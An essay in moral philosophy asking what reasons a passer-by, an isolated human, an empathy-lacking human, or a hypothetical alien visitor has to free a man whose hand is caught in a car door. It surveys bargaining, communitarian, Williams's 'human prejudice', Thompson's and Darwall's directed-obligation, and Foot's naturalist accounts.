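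Lomasky objects that the explanation does not account for even a weak duty to help. Self-interested rich bargainers should have rejected any such duty, because they would often have to give charity and would almost never receive it. Harman could answer that a little charity discourages the poor from revolting. This would explain a duty to help poor people who might revolt, but not a duty to help a lone man whose hand is caught in a car door.

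Lomasky also takes up an objection by Christopher New. Suppose one man is strong but poor and another is weak but rich. The rich man would gladly agree that neither should harm the other. The strong man would refuse, because he has little to fear from the rich man and could take his money. The duty not to harm would then be no easier to explain than the duty to help.

Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, reports that Harman answered New's objection by saying that "The rich can afford armies." This is a reasonable reply about many human societies, where wealth and strength often go together. Lomasky responded that the poor are usually more numerous, which also gives them strength, so it is hard to predict what bargain the two groups would make. He raised two further cases. Infants have almost no bargaining power, yet we count killing them as a serious harm. And rich and poor are about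 equally likely to need a new organ, so we would expect them to agree more easily on redistributing organs than on redistributing income. The second case is awkward for Harman because it is his own example of the surgeon.

Lomasky thinks that even if the bargaining story were true, learning it would weaken our confidence in the result. Someone who discovered that the duty to help is weak only because the rich would concede no more might well decide that it ought to be stronger. Harman replied that this reaction assumes that relativism is false. Lomasky agreed, but said that Harman was supposed to be explaining our moral intuitions, so he can't set some aside because they conflict with his theory. I think Lomasky is right, though his point counts against Harman's explanation and does not show that our intuitions are correct.

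Lomasky prefers an explanation based on natural rights, in the tradition of John Locke. To harm someone is to interfere with a life that is his to lead. A strong duty to help would also interfere with people's lives, because everyone would always be on call for anyone they could benefit. We can plan our lives so as to avoid harming others, but we can't plan to avoid being in a position to help, since that depends on what other people need and want.

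In *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980), Harman claimed that relativism is compatible with natural rights and provides their only plausible foundation. Lomasky answered that the two are logically incompatible. Harman had defined natural rights as rights that people have simply because they are people, but rights that come from an agreement belong only to those it includes. If some claims were so compelling that every rational being had to accept them, the reasons for accepting them would be enough to establish the rights without any bargaining.

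This difference matters when the stronger party is a visitor. If human beings have rights simply because each of us has a life to lead, even an invulnerable visitor must respect them. But Lomasky admits that he has not argued for the truth of such a theory. He has shown only that bargaining is not the only possible explanation of the difference between harming and helping. Anyone who wants to appeal to rights against the visitor still has to explain why it has reason to respect them.

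### Six by agreement, nine by force

A visitor that wants something we own is in a similar position to New's strong but poor man. Suppose it would gain 6 by making an agreement with us and 9 by taking what it wants. If we can't retaliate, it gains 3 more by taking. It has a reason to agree only if its expected loss from our retaliation is more than 3.

If we have a 50 per cent chance of inflicting a loss of 8, the visitor's expected loss is 4. Seizure is then worth 9 − 4 = 5, so the visitor does better to accept the 6. If half of our weapons stop working and the chance falls to 25 per cent, the expected loss is only 2. Seizure is then worth 7, so the visitor no longer has a reason to agree.

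| Chance that we retaliate successfully | Visitor's loss if we do | Value of seizure | Value of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 25 per cent | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 50 per cent | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The table leaves out what the seizure would do to us. We might lose a few tons of iron or all our drinking water, and the visitor's calculation would be the same unless the difference affected how well we could fight back. A more destructive attack could even be better for the visitor. Suppose it could reduce our chance of retaliating from 50 to 25 per cent by also burning our cities. It would then have no reason to agree, because it could do us so much harm.

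People bargain to protect their own well-being, so a contractarian, someone who bases morality on agreement, might reply that well-being still matters. Our own suffering gives us a reason to want an agreement, but it gives the visitor a reason only if we can make the visitor better or worse off because of it. Gauthier accepted that a morality tied to mutual benefit similarly leaves out humans born with disabilities so severe that they cannot contribute.

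Constrained maximisation does not protect the helpless either, because Gauthier's argument applies only when both sides do better by cooperating than they would with no agreement. An invulnerable visitor gets 9 with no agreement and 6 with one, so it would not make an agreement in the first place. His argument could help in the 50 per cent case, where a visitor might promise peace while planning to attack once we had disarmed. If we could recognise such plans, only a visitor that meant to keep its word would get the 6.

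### What the weaker side can offer

Hume thought that the boundaries of justice widen when separate societies begin to deal with one another for their mutual advantage. So the visitor would perhaps treat us better if it expected to stay. Suppose that after a seizure we would refuse to deal with it again and it could take nothing more by force. Seizure would bring it 9 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while an agreement would bring 6 every year, so by the end of the second year it would have 12 from agreement instead of 9 from seizure. However, if it could seize 9 every year, it would have 90 after ten years instead of 60. Long contact therefore makes matters worse for us unless we can withhold something from the visitor, in which case it helps.

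The visitor may also be unsure how strong we are. Even a 1 per cent chance that we have a weapon that would inflict a loss of 400 on it adds an expected loss of 4, which is enough to make agreement better. So a cautious visitor could have a reason to spare people who are in fact defenceless. But it would have just as good a reason to send spies, and it would lose its reason to spare us if they reported that we had no such weapon. It might worry instead that an even stronger species would one day treat it as it had treated us. That would give it a reason to spare us only if its treatment of us was likely to affect what that species did.

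A better reply is that force cannot obtain everything. A visitor could take our iron, but it might also want friendship, honest advice or music, which frightened people may be unable or unwilling to give. If these added 4 to the value of an agreement, it would be worth 10, and the visitor would do better to agree even if we were completely defenceless. Hume described something similar between the sexes. He thought that men, if united, were strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women's charm and skill commonly broke up the alliance and won them a share in society's rights. His explanation is patronising, and it makes women's rights depend on having something to offer men.

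The visitor's wants would still determine whom it had a reason to spare. If it wanted only music, it could make an agreement with the musicians and ignore everyone else. Perhaps the best answer a contractarian can give to Lomasky's question about infants is that people with bargaining power can use it for those who have none. The musicians, for example, might refuse to play unless the visitor spared their children. But an orphan whom no musician cared about would have no protection, despite being able to suffer as much as any other child.

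Harman includes the weak in a different way. He says that our objection to cruelty to animals comes from a desire for coherence rather than from an agreement with them, since it seems arbitrary to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals. This desire competes with people's other desires and their reluctance to change, which he thinks explains why our attitudes to animals are weak and wavering. Slaves are in a stronger position than animals because they can organise and threaten to revolt.

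If the visitors had a rule against hurting one another, coherence could give them some reason to extend it to us. The strength of that reason would depend on why they had the rule. If they adopted it because they disliked suffering, leaving us out would be arbitrary, but if they adopted it only to avoid retaliation, it wouldn't be arbitrary to leave out anyone who can't retaliate.

### Bargaining beside the car

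The human raised in isolation has never taken part in any convention. Hume says that a being who could live and reproduce entirely alone would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. This human is not self-sufficient in that way, and he might start a convention by helping first and hoping that others would do the same. But if he is about to return to isolation, mutual advantage gives him no reason to open the door, though his sympathy may still give him one.

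This foundation does better than the last one for the human without empathy. He lives among people who can punish him or refuse to help him, and his own hand may get caught one day, so he has a reason to support a practice of easy rescues even though he feels nothing for the man. Whether he has a reason to lift the handle when nobody is watching depends on whether Gauthier can adequately answer the knave.

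The sympathetic visitor needs no agreement, because it already wants to help. An agreement would be useful if the visitor's other desires outweighed its sympathy, but only if we could offer it something or threaten it.

The last visitor has a reason to bargain with us if it needs our cooperation or fears our weapons. Harman's explanation suggests that even then it would accept a rule against harming us more readily than a duty to help us, because it would seldom need our help. So it could have a reason not to slam the door on the man's hand without having any reason to open the door.

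## Reasons that rest on a shared life, and what one being owes another

Communitarian philosophers think that belonging with someone can itself be a source of reasons, even if, unlike a partner in a bargain, he has nothing to offer and nobody ever agreed to the relationship. A woman who sits up all night with her sick father may gain nothing by it, and if asked why she did it, she would probably say that he is her father. Communitarians think this answer can be complete. A passer-by might then have a reason to free the man at the car that a visitor from another planet lacks, because the passer-by lives in the same town as the man or belongs to the same people.

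### Ties that nobody chose

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), the American philosopher Michael Sandel criticised theories in which a person exists before choosing his attachments. Sandel thinks some attachments partly make us who we are. In *Justice* (2009), he tells the story of a French pilot in the Second World War who is ordered to bomb his own village. The pilot accepts that the raid is necessary and knows that someone else will fly it, but refuses to do so himself. Sandel suggests that if we admire the pilot, it is because he recognises a special tie to the villagers.

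The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes a similar claim in *After Virtue* (1981). He argues that each of us is born somebody's child and a citizen of some place, and that we inherit debts and expectations with these roles. He criticises a young German who thinks that because he was born after 1945, what the Nazis did to Jews has no bearing on his relations with his Jewish contemporaries. MacIntyre thinks the young man misunderstands who he is, even though he has done nothing wrong himself.

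Reasons of this kind depend on an actual history. The pilot has a reason to spare the village because he grew up there, and the mere possibility of his having grown up there would not be enough. So a visitor could not have this reason on the day it landed, however well it would have fitted in. It might acquire a similar reason if it settled in the village and raised its young among the villagers.

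Sandel also believes in natural duties, such as the duty to avoid cruelty, which we owe to people simply as people. If helping the man at the car is a natural duty, the passer-by has it whether or not the two belong to the same community. Membership would then explain why a brother has an extra reason to stop, but not where the stranger's reason comes from.

MacIntyre's later book *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) tries to connect the two. We all survive childhood only because other people cared for us without calculating what they would get back. We therefore owe care in turn, often to different people from those who looked after us, and MacIntyre thinks the virtue this requires extends to strangers in urgent need. This covers the man at the car, but the argument depends on how human beings grow up. A visitor whose species hatches fully able to look after itself has received no care to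 pass on.

Bad communities are a problem for any view of this kind. Harman's killer grew up in Murder, Incorporated and honours its members as his family. If belonging is enough to create reasons, he seems to have a reason to kill Ortcutt. MacIntyre says that people who find their moral identity in a community need not accept its moral limitations and can rebel against it. This is sensible, but the killer would have good reason to rebel only if something other than his membership counted against the murder.

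### Being able to live together

The theory of Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher working in South Africa, gives less weight to history. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), he starts from the saying, common in southern Africa, that a person is a person through other persons. He looks for a principle that would explain many moral judgments common in sub-Saharan societies, though he does not claim to report what all Africans believe. He proposes, roughly, that an act is right insofar as it develops harmony between people and reduces discord.

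Harmony in Metz's sense combines two relations. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we" and work together towards common goals. They are in solidarity when they care about one another's well-being and act for one another's sake. Either relation can exist without the other. Workers may identify with a firm whose managers don't care about them, and someone who gives anonymously to charity shows solidarity with people who will never think of him as part of their group. The ideal is a friendly community with both.

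Metz's *An African Theory of Moral Status* (2012) bases a being's moral status on whether it could enter such a relation. A being that could both give and receive care has full moral status, and one that could only receive it, like many animals, has partial status. The man at the car therefore has full status for a passer-by who has never met him, and would have it for a visitor too, because Metz doesn't require a shared past as Sandel's example of the pilot does.

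Metz's definition of moral status covers who deserves concern, but not whether a particular outsider has a reason to show it. His theory suggests two answers to that second question. One is that an agent is bound only if it could live in harmony with others. The sympathetic visitor can make plans with us and care how our lives go, so it would have a reason to lift the handle on its first afternoon on Earth. The last visitor could make plans with us but could not care about us for our own sake. It is capable of at most half of what harmony requires, so on this answer it has no reason to help.

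Alternatively, harmony may be so valuable that every agent has a reason to respect those capable of it. The last visitor would then be bound too, but its reason would come from the man's value rather than from its own place in a shared life. Someone who doubts that human suffering gives the visitor a reason will also doubt that the human capacity for friendship does.

The first answer also needs more support. A woman with a good voice could join the local choir, but this gives her no reason to attend rehearsals. If being able to enter a relation is enough to create reasons in the case of harmony, harmony must have some feature that choirs lack. Metz can say that harmony is far more important, but then he is appealing to its value again.

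### Siding with human beings

In a late essay, *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams considers loyalty to humanity as a whole and defends our habit of giving special weight to the fact that someone is human. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can before learning anything else about them. The philosopher Peter Singer and other critics call this habit speciesism and compare it with racism.

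Williams replies that human beings are important to us, and that we do not have to think they are important to the universe, which has no point of view from which anything could be important. He also thinks favoring human beings differs from racism, because racists who had to justify themselves usually made up further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. He admits that this difference does not prove that favoring human beings isn't a prejudice.

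Williams then imagines the arrival of more powerful beings who are kind, reasonable and have long experience of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity, appealing to loyalty to their species. Williams thinks we already have this ethical concept but seldom need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

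Williams makes the case harder by supposing that these fair-minded visitors conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they have removed us. Someone who believes that the correct moral principles are the same for all rational beings might have to agree with them. If he felt reluctant, he could not rule out that his reluctance was one more prejudice. Williams says that only one question then seems to be left: "Which side are you on?"

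Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Grau (2016), who quotes this answer in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, admires its candour but sides with Williams. Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would decide to remove us. But if removal were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it.

The choice between loyalty and surrender is less forced than either of them suggests. Someone could believe that every rational being, human or not, has a right not to be killed for the sake of a better universe. He could then resist the visitors on principle, and would equally oppose humans who wanted to exterminate the visitors. Williams's example is a serious problem for utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, but not for everyone who rejects the human prejudice.

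Williams also attacks the ideal observer, a figure who takes in everybody's suffering equally and whom many utilitarians use to explain impartial concern. Williams argues that if we took in all that suffering for even a few seconds, we would find it unendurable and would want to annihilate the planet. Singer objected that he had always counted happiness as well as suffering. Grau answers for Williams that anyone who felt so much agony would be beyond consolation. That may be true, but an observer's inability to bear the suffering would not show that it is morally irrelevant.

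Julian Savulescu, another of the critics Grau discusses, argues that species membership is too arbitrary to matter. Suppose we found out that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not treat our silicon friends any worse. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's concept, and that we would go on applying the everyday idea to the silicon people. This is a good reply, but it makes the boundary of the group flexible. If silicon people count as human because they have always lived as we do, a visitor that lived among us long enough might come to count too.

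Loyalty to human beings gives the passer-by a reason to help the man as one of his own kind, but it gives the visitors no such reason. If anything, it suggests that they have an equally good reason to side with one another when their interests conflict with ours. Williams would expect this, since he thinks reasons differ with the agent's commitments. He also thinks that human sympathy can properly extend to other animals, but he regards this as a fact about the human outlook, and we cannot assume that the visitors' outlook contains anything similar.

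### Doing wrong and wronging someone

Having a reason to benefit someone is different from owing it to them. If a man promises his neighbour a lift to the station and then stays in bed, other people may agree that he behaved badly, but she has a complaint that nobody else has, because he made the promise to her. *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, a paper by the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, points out that an account of promising would be inadequate if it left this out, even if it correctly listed which promises we must keep.

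In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the American philosopher Michael Thompson contrasts "X did wrong", which describes one agent, with "X wronged Y", which relates two. For example, someone who lies in reply to an unfairly intrusive question may feel ashamed and think he did wrong, but he does not seem to have wronged the person who asked it.

The law contains a similar contrast. A jury's guilty verdict is about the defendant. Any victim has the same place in that verdict as a rare bird or an old building that the law protects. But in a private lawsuit, one party claims that the other has wronged her and must make it up to her.

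The second form matters most when wronging one person would help others. Thompson imagines a woman, Sylvia, whose organs could save five patients. Killing her would be wrong, and most of us would say it would wrong her. This would still be true if her death prevented several murders. Her claim not to be killed seems to hold between her and whoever might kill her, however much good the killing would do for others.

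One might try to explain such claims through well-being. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, proposed roughly that one person has a right against another when the first person's interest is enough to put the other under a duty. Thompson cites Frances Kamm's objection that a duty might rest on someone's interest without being owed to her. Even if a man had a duty to pray for a sick friend's recovery, for example, the friend might have no right to his prayers. Raz could reply that the interest must ground the duty in the right way, but then he has to say what the right way is, and that seems to be what he was trying to explain.

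### Lombards, Schlombards and the same game twice

Thompson asks what could join two agents so that one can wrong the other. In law, games and etiquette, a system that includes both agents joins them. Two people can share one such system without sharing another. In an imaginary Roman Empire, for example, a slave has no standing in the courts, but his master can cheat him at chess if they both know how to play.

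According to Thompson, such a system can exist only if its members typically come to understand it, and it is no accident that they understand the same one. There can be exceptions, such as a baby, who can be morally wronged without understanding morality because it belongs to a class whose members normally come to understand it. But if one party thinks "I owe this to her", the other must belong to a class whose members can typically think "he owes this to me" and mean the same kind of debt.

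To show how strict this condition is, Thompson describes two peoples who live on opposite sides of the Alps and have never met. The Lombards settle disputes by an ancient system of private law. By coincidence, the Schlombards have an identical system, and they call themselves "Lombards" in a language that sounds the same. One day a Lombard meets a Schlombard in the mountains. They bargain, perform the ritual that seals a contract and shake hands.

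Thompson argues that the Lombard and the Schlombard have made no contract. The Lombard thinks he has a claim under Lombard law, and the Schlombard thinks he has a duty under Schlombard law, but the two laws are connected only by their resemblance. Similarly, if the Lombards had learned chess from Roman soldiers and the Schlombards had independently invented "tzschess", with exactly the same rules, a Lombard and a Schlombard who sat down at a board for the first time would not yet be playing any game together.

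For a third example, suppose that God gives each Hebrew household its own list of commandments, and that every list happens to forbid killing any reasonable creature. Because each household is under a separate law, a man who kills his neighbour breaks his own household's law but does not, under that law, wrong the neighbour. Even if God gave all the Hebrews a single law, it would protect a visiting Martian only as environmental law protects rare birds. The Hebrews would have a duty not to kill the Martian, but they would not owe that duty to the Martian.

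So a visitor could have a strong reason not to hurt us, and even be under a strict law against it, without owing us anything.

### Three candidates and what is wrong with each

Sylvia's claim not to be killed does not depend on any court or game, so Thompson looks for something else that joins a just person to her. He considers three candidates and finds a serious difficulty with each.

**A shared practice.** Thompson attributes this view to Hume, who traced justice to convention. It meets the condition easily, because people who grow up in the same practice get their ideas of what they owe one another from the same source. But it leaves out everyone who does not share the practice. Hume thought kindness would protect outsiders. Thompson replies that well-meaning imperialists could, out of kindness, kill some stubborn opponents to bring better customs to the rest, and on this view they would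 not wrong the people they killed. Thompson thinks a just person cannot accept this, and so cannot regard her own sense of justice as merely a local practice.

**A shared life form.** The second view comes from Aristotle, and Thompson also finds it in Foot's late work. If developing a sense of justice is part of growing up well as a human being, it is no accident that people on different continents can recognise what they owe one another, even if they share no customs.

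Thompson's first worry is about how we could know what justice requires. He believes that Stalin wronged the blind wandering minstrels of Ukraine by having them shot. If this is a truth about the human life form, we might expect to learn it by studying human beings, as we learn about the liver, but nobody finds out whether the massacre was unjust that way. A defender of the view would have to show that human beings can know some things about their own life form from the inside.

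The second worry is about Martians and the inhabitants of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose people are exactly like us but have a separate origin, and so belong to a different life form. On this view, a human who met one of these twins could not wrong him. Thompson answers that other virtues might protect the twin, and that our reactions to science fiction are much less reliable than what we learned in the twentieth century about killing people for the sake of fine ideals. He also allows that practices might eventually unite different species, though not at their first meeting.

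**Personhood as such.** The third view, which Thompson associates with Kant, is that a just person is joined to every reasoning agent. This seems to include everyone it should, but the class of agents may be too mixed. Some possible agents might never acquire the idea of owing someone something, and others might acquire it only by a freak accident. A duty to spare them all would protect some of them only in the way the Hebrews' law protects the Martian.

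We could try to limit the class to reasoning beings who have the idea of owing. But a Martian and a human being who each developed the idea independently would be like the Lombard and the Schlombard. Requiring them to have the same idea doesn't help, because Thompson wants to know what would make it the same. Kant's answer is that a single law of reason is present in every being that reasons, even if something has kept it from developing. Thompson's only objection is that this is hard to reconcile with an even mildly naturalistic picture of the world. He mainly criticizes modern Kantians who keep Kant's conclusion without his metaphysics.

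The weakest part of the puzzle is the claim that identical ideas of justice are not enough unless they have a common source. Suppose the Lombard hands over his cheese in the mountains and the Schlombard, who believes he owes payment, runs off without paying. Perhaps no court could enforce the contract, but the Lombard has surely been cheated. Thompson can agree, because both men are human and may share a deeper justice than their laws. But if a Martian trader with the same belief did the same, it is hard to see why the Lombard should withdraw his complaint. Both traders understood the deal and relied on each other's understanding of it, and it is unclear why that understanding would need a single origin.

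Thompson would call this an intuition about science fiction. Still, it suggests that if two beings can understand each other's claims, one may be able to wrong the other even if they have no common history.

### Getting someone off your foot

Darwall tries to explain what we owe one another through the demands we can make. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), he compares two ways of getting a man to move off your foot. One is to get him to see that you are in pain and make him want it to stop. If this works, he will see your pain as bad and as a reason for anyone who can end it to do so, and he happens to be well placed to end it. You don't need to speak to him, since a whimper might be enough.

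If a man is standing on your foot, you could tell him that it hurts, or you could demand that he get off. Darwall thinks the demand gives the man a different kind of reason, a "second-personal" one, whose force depends on your authority to make the demand. If the man accepts your authority, he must also accept that you may complain if he stays where he is. This reason is agent-relative because it concerns how he is treating you, whereas your pain could give any bystander a reason to help.

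Darwall distinguishes respecting a right or a moral obligation from simply obeying a rule. Someone might never tread on anybody's feet, and think that nothing could justify doing so, but deny that anyone has the authority to demand that he refrain. According to Darwall, he cannot think that people have a right to his restraint, or that he is morally obliged to show it, because moral obligation always involves being answerable to someone.

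Darwall defines authority, valid demand, responsibility to someone and second-personal reason in terms of one another. He claims that a conclusion containing any of these four notions needs at least one premise that also contains one of them. So the fact that the man at the car is in terrible pain does not by itself imply that a passer-by owes him help. We would also need a premise about what people may demand of one another.

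A demand makes sense only if the person addressed can recognise the speaker's authority to make it. In the interview *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) says that a speaker who puts forward a claim as legitimate presupposes that she has the standing to make it and that it gives the other person a distinctive reason to comply. Ordering a falling rock to stop would be pointless, but a passer-by who hears a man say "Open the door!" and understands the request may owe him help even while refusing it.

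*The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall's main book on the subject, bases these demands on what free and rational agents could all accept. According to a review of the book, the moral community demands that its members comply with principles that none of them could reasonably reject as a free and rational agent. This description doesn't mention human feelings or customs, so a visitor could qualify as a member. But Darwall's view seems open to Thompson's objection to modern Kantians. Thompson would presumably ask what makes the authority that a visitor recognises the same as the authority we claim.

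Darwall's view also faces a problem when nobody makes a demand. According to *Rights and the second-person standpoint*, he holds both that addressing people gives them reasons they would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation works this way, which leads to a dilemma. If the man at the car has fainted, and his claim on the passer-by depends on an actual demand, he has lost that claim, which seems wrong. Darwall can say that the demand need only be one that someone could address to the passer-by, or that the moral community is always making it. But then the reason exists before anyone speaks, and the speech seems only to point it out.

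More seriously, presupposing something does not make it true. The man who shouts at the last visitor may have to assume that it can recognise his authority, but he could be wrong about the visitor or about his authority. Darwall notes that a sceptic such as Hume's knave can agree that morality purports to give reasons of this kind and still deny that it does. His analysis explains what someone must believe to make a moral demand, but showing that the belief is correct takes further argument.

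### A being that nobody can address

A fifth being might be a visitor whose species lives alone from birth. It understands pain and can plan far ahead, but it lacks the concepts of a complaint, an apology and a right, and could never acquire them. If we shouted at it, it would hear only the noise humans make when they want something. On Darwall's account it owes us nothing, because it could not understand a demand as a demand.

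Darwall's first way of moving the man off your foot suggests that a solitary visitor could still have a reason to lift the handle, because the man's reason to move came from the pain and did not depend on anyone's authority. Darwall also uses the example of logic. We ought not to believe things that contradict what follows from premises we know, although usually nobody has the standing to demand this of us. So a being can have reasons even if it cannot answer to anyone. A solitary visitor that believed it could walk through a wall, for example, would have a reason to change its mind.

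This shows that such a being can have reasons of some kind, but not that a stranger's pain is one of them. Darwall assumes that it is in the example of the foot, without trying to prove it there. If he is right about pain, perhaps the solitary visitor ought to free the man. It would be a pity if it walked on, but the man would have no grievance against it.

### Who owes the man anything?

Thompson's three candidates differ on which of our four beings could wrong the man by leaving him there. In the table, we assume that people owe one another help when it is this easy to give, though they might not if justice only forbids harm.

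| Being | Shared practice | Shared life form | Personhood as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human raised in isolation | No | Yes | Yes |
| A human without empathy who lives in society | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A visitor of another species who feels sympathy for humans | No | No | Yes |
| A visitor who lacks all three | No | No | Yes |

The human raised in isolation has no village and no inherited roles, so Sandel's ties of solidarity give him no reason to stop. He could live in harmony with others if he had the chance, which may be enough for Metz. Williams's resisters would count him as one of their own, but he might never have thought of himself as belonging to a species, and so might feel no loyalty to it.

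For the human without empathy, the results are almost the opposite of those based on sympathy. He has grown up among people who looked after him, and he knows what they expect. If membership creates reasons, he has them even though he feels nothing for the man. Metz's theory is less clear about him, because he can share projects with other people but may be unable to care about those people for their own sake. On Darwall's view, it matters whether he can hold himself answerable to others, and someone might be able to do this without being moved by their pain.

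The sympathetic visitor would gladly help, and Metz can say it has a reason to. But on two of the three candidates, it would not wrong the man by walking on, because it shares no practice or life form with him. Any help it gave would be a kindness it did not owe him. If it stayed and came to share our ways of making and answering claims, it could begin to owe us things.

The last visitor has no past with us, feels no loyalty to us and could not live in solidarity with us, so it has no reason based on a shared life to lift the handle. If Darwall is right, it might still owe the man help, provided it can recognise his authority to demand it. It would have to be able to see his shout as a claim on it, which takes more than knowing what pain is or being good at predicting what angry people will do. We cannot tell from our description of the visitor whether it has this ability.

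## Reasons that rest on human nature

Thompson considered whether a shared life form could join two people so that one could wrong the other. Foot tried to use human nature to explain something more basic, which is why anyone has moral reasons at all. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that moral judgments belong to a special kind of evaluation that applies only to living things. In her view, a human who ignores other people's needs is defective, much as an oak with shallow roots is defective. If Foot is right, the passer-by has a reason to open the car door because he is human, even if he feels no sympathy, expects nothing in return and has never belonged to a community.

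### Bobcats, jellyfish and peacocks

Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, points out that a field guide's statement that the bobcat has four legs would still be true if most bobcats lost a leg in accidents. The statement therefore describes the kind of animal a bobcat is, not all or even most bobcats. Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgments, and the kind of living thing they describe a life form. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, repeats Thompson's example of the umbrella jellyfish. We can say that it has 140 tentacles even if the average has never been exactly 140, and that it grows from an egg into an adult even though far more eggs die than survive.

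These judgments set a standard for individuals. If the bobcat has four legs and this one has three, then this one is defective in that respect, whatever anybody would prefer. Clewell (2011) notes in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* that a sawmill owner wants an oak to be thick and straight, while a painter may prefer a dead and gnarled one. But what makes an oak good as an oak depends on what oaks need for their own way of life, not on what either person wants from it.

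Foot added that the absence of a feature is a defect only if the feature plays some part in the life of the species. In her interview with Voorhoeve, she compared the peacock's tail with a little patch of blue on a blue tit. A peacock needs its colours to attract a mate, so a drab peacock is defective. As far as Foot knew, the blue patch does nothing for the blue tit, so a bird without it would only be unusual. What counts as a defect depends on the conditions in which the species normally lives. A gentle lion might do better in a zoo, but it would still be defective.

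### From the deer to the drinker

Foot thought that we judge human beings in the same way as we judge plants and animals, although humans need different things. A deer, for example, needs to be swift. Humans need temperance because they can learn what alcohol does to them and control their desire for it, whereas animals that liked alcohol and had plenty of it would probably drink themselves to death. Foot asked where, between judging a deer's swiftness and judging a person's temperance, we are supposed to have switched to another kind of evaluation.

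For Foot, moral evaluation is about the will, meaning a person's ability to recognise reasons and act on them. Poor eyesight, like a defect of the will, is a natural defect, but it may simply be bad luck. We are responsible, however, for our conception of how to act, and we can answer criticism of it, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot*.

Applied to the passer-by, Foot's argument has five steps:

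1. Human beings live by recognising and acting on reasons, and an individual can do this well or badly.
2. Whether he does it well depends on what human beings need in order to live well.
3. Human beings need help from one another.
4. So someone who sees nothing in another person's serious need that counts in favour of helping is reasoning defectively.
5. So he has a reason to help, whether or not he recognises it.

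Concern for other people's well-being appears at two steps. At step 3 it is part of the explanation, because children, invalids and anyone whose hand is caught in a door need somebody else to act for them, just as wolves need to hunt together and bees need a colony. At step 4 a good passer-by only has to recognise that the man is in pain and needs help, and need not think about the human species. Foot's *Rationality and Goodness* (2004) lists the fact that an action is likely to be seriously helpful or harmful to others among the facts that give people pro tanto reasons.

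Clewell puts the third step in terms of each person's own success. Someone who knows that he depends on other people would be irrational to ignore them. This version would not persuade Hume's knave, who can cheat without losing anyone's help. The argument works better if it is about the species. Foot counted having fewer than 32 teeth as an imperfection, even in someone who can chew perfectly well without the rest. Likewise, a person lucky enough never to need help would still be defective if he saw no reason to give it. Foot's account therefore covers people whom a bargaining theory leaves out.

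In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse gave a more detailed version of the standard, in which we judge a social animal by how well its features serve four ends: its own survival, the continuance of its species, its characteristic enjoyments and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. Human character traits have to serve the same ends, though reason gives us many ways of serving them. Concern for the people around us easily passes this test. Hursthouse was less sure about a completely impersonal benevolence, which would give a stranger's child as much weight as one's own, because human beings raise their children through strong family ties. Small kindnesses to strangers, such as opening a door, take nothing away from anyone's children, but on this theory we have reason to promote other people's well-being only as far as suits a human way of life.

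Critics suspect Foot and Hursthouse of leaving out the unattractive parts of human nature. Cheating and cruelty are common too, and they may have helped some of our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Woodcock, following Elijah Millgram, calls this objection the Pollyanna Problem. Neo-Aristotelians answer that natural-historical judgments are not statistical, so cruelty is not part of how human beings should live just because it is common. They also do not base their account of human nature on evolutionary biology. According to Moosavi, they think we each know the human life form partly from the inside, as our own. This protects the theory from awkward findings about our ancestors, but it also makes it harder to tell whether we have discovered that concern for others belongs to human nature or included it because we approve of it.

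### The farm boy and the smoker

Step 5 is the hardest to accept. Foot would have rejected it in 1972, when she thought reasons depend on desires. She changed her mind because of an argument by the American philosopher Warren Quinn, which *Rationality and Goodness* illustrates with a letter from a farm boy in the Sudetenland. In February 1944 he wrote to his parents that he and a friend were going to die because they had refused to join the SS. Presumably he wanted to live, and joining would have saved his life, so a theory based on desire or self-interest has trouble explaining why his refusal was rational. Quinn asked why rationality should matter so much to us if shameful acts could be rational. He thought we should reject a theory of rationality if it implies that the boy should have joined the SS.

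Quinn's argument starts from our conviction that joining the SS would have been shameful. The visitor with the river chart might ask, just as sincerely, why rationality should matter if it could recommend leaving the chart unfinished.

Foot also argued against the view that rationality means pursuing whatever one cares about. She asked Voorhoeve to consider a young smoker who cares whether he will be well dressed at 40 but not whether he will be healthy. Most of us would call the smoker silly. If he is failing to respond to a reason, then not all reasons depend on what a person cares about. It is then hard to explain why imprudence is a defect of reason while lack of charity is not. Foot thought both are failures to respond to something human beings need. Her argument challenges anyone who accepts that prudence gives us reasons but doubts that morality does. It has less force against Williams,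 who treated prudence the same way as morality.

### The wolf that learned to reason

McDowell doubts that a rational being has to treat its species' needs as reasons to act. Deligiorgi (2019), in *Moral Natural Norms*, quotes his example of a wolf that acquires the power of reason. The wolf can now step back from its impulse to hunt with the others, and it wonders whether to idle through the hunt and still take a share of the prey. It can accept the fact that wolves need to pool their energies for their style of hunting to work, and still wonder why it should contribute.

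David Copp and David Sobel, two critics of Foot, ask a similar question about human beings, which is why anyone should especially care about being a good one. We can call something a good or bad specimen without thinking that it ought to be a good one. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, mention someone who says that all the land mines in a field are defective and that this is how they should be.

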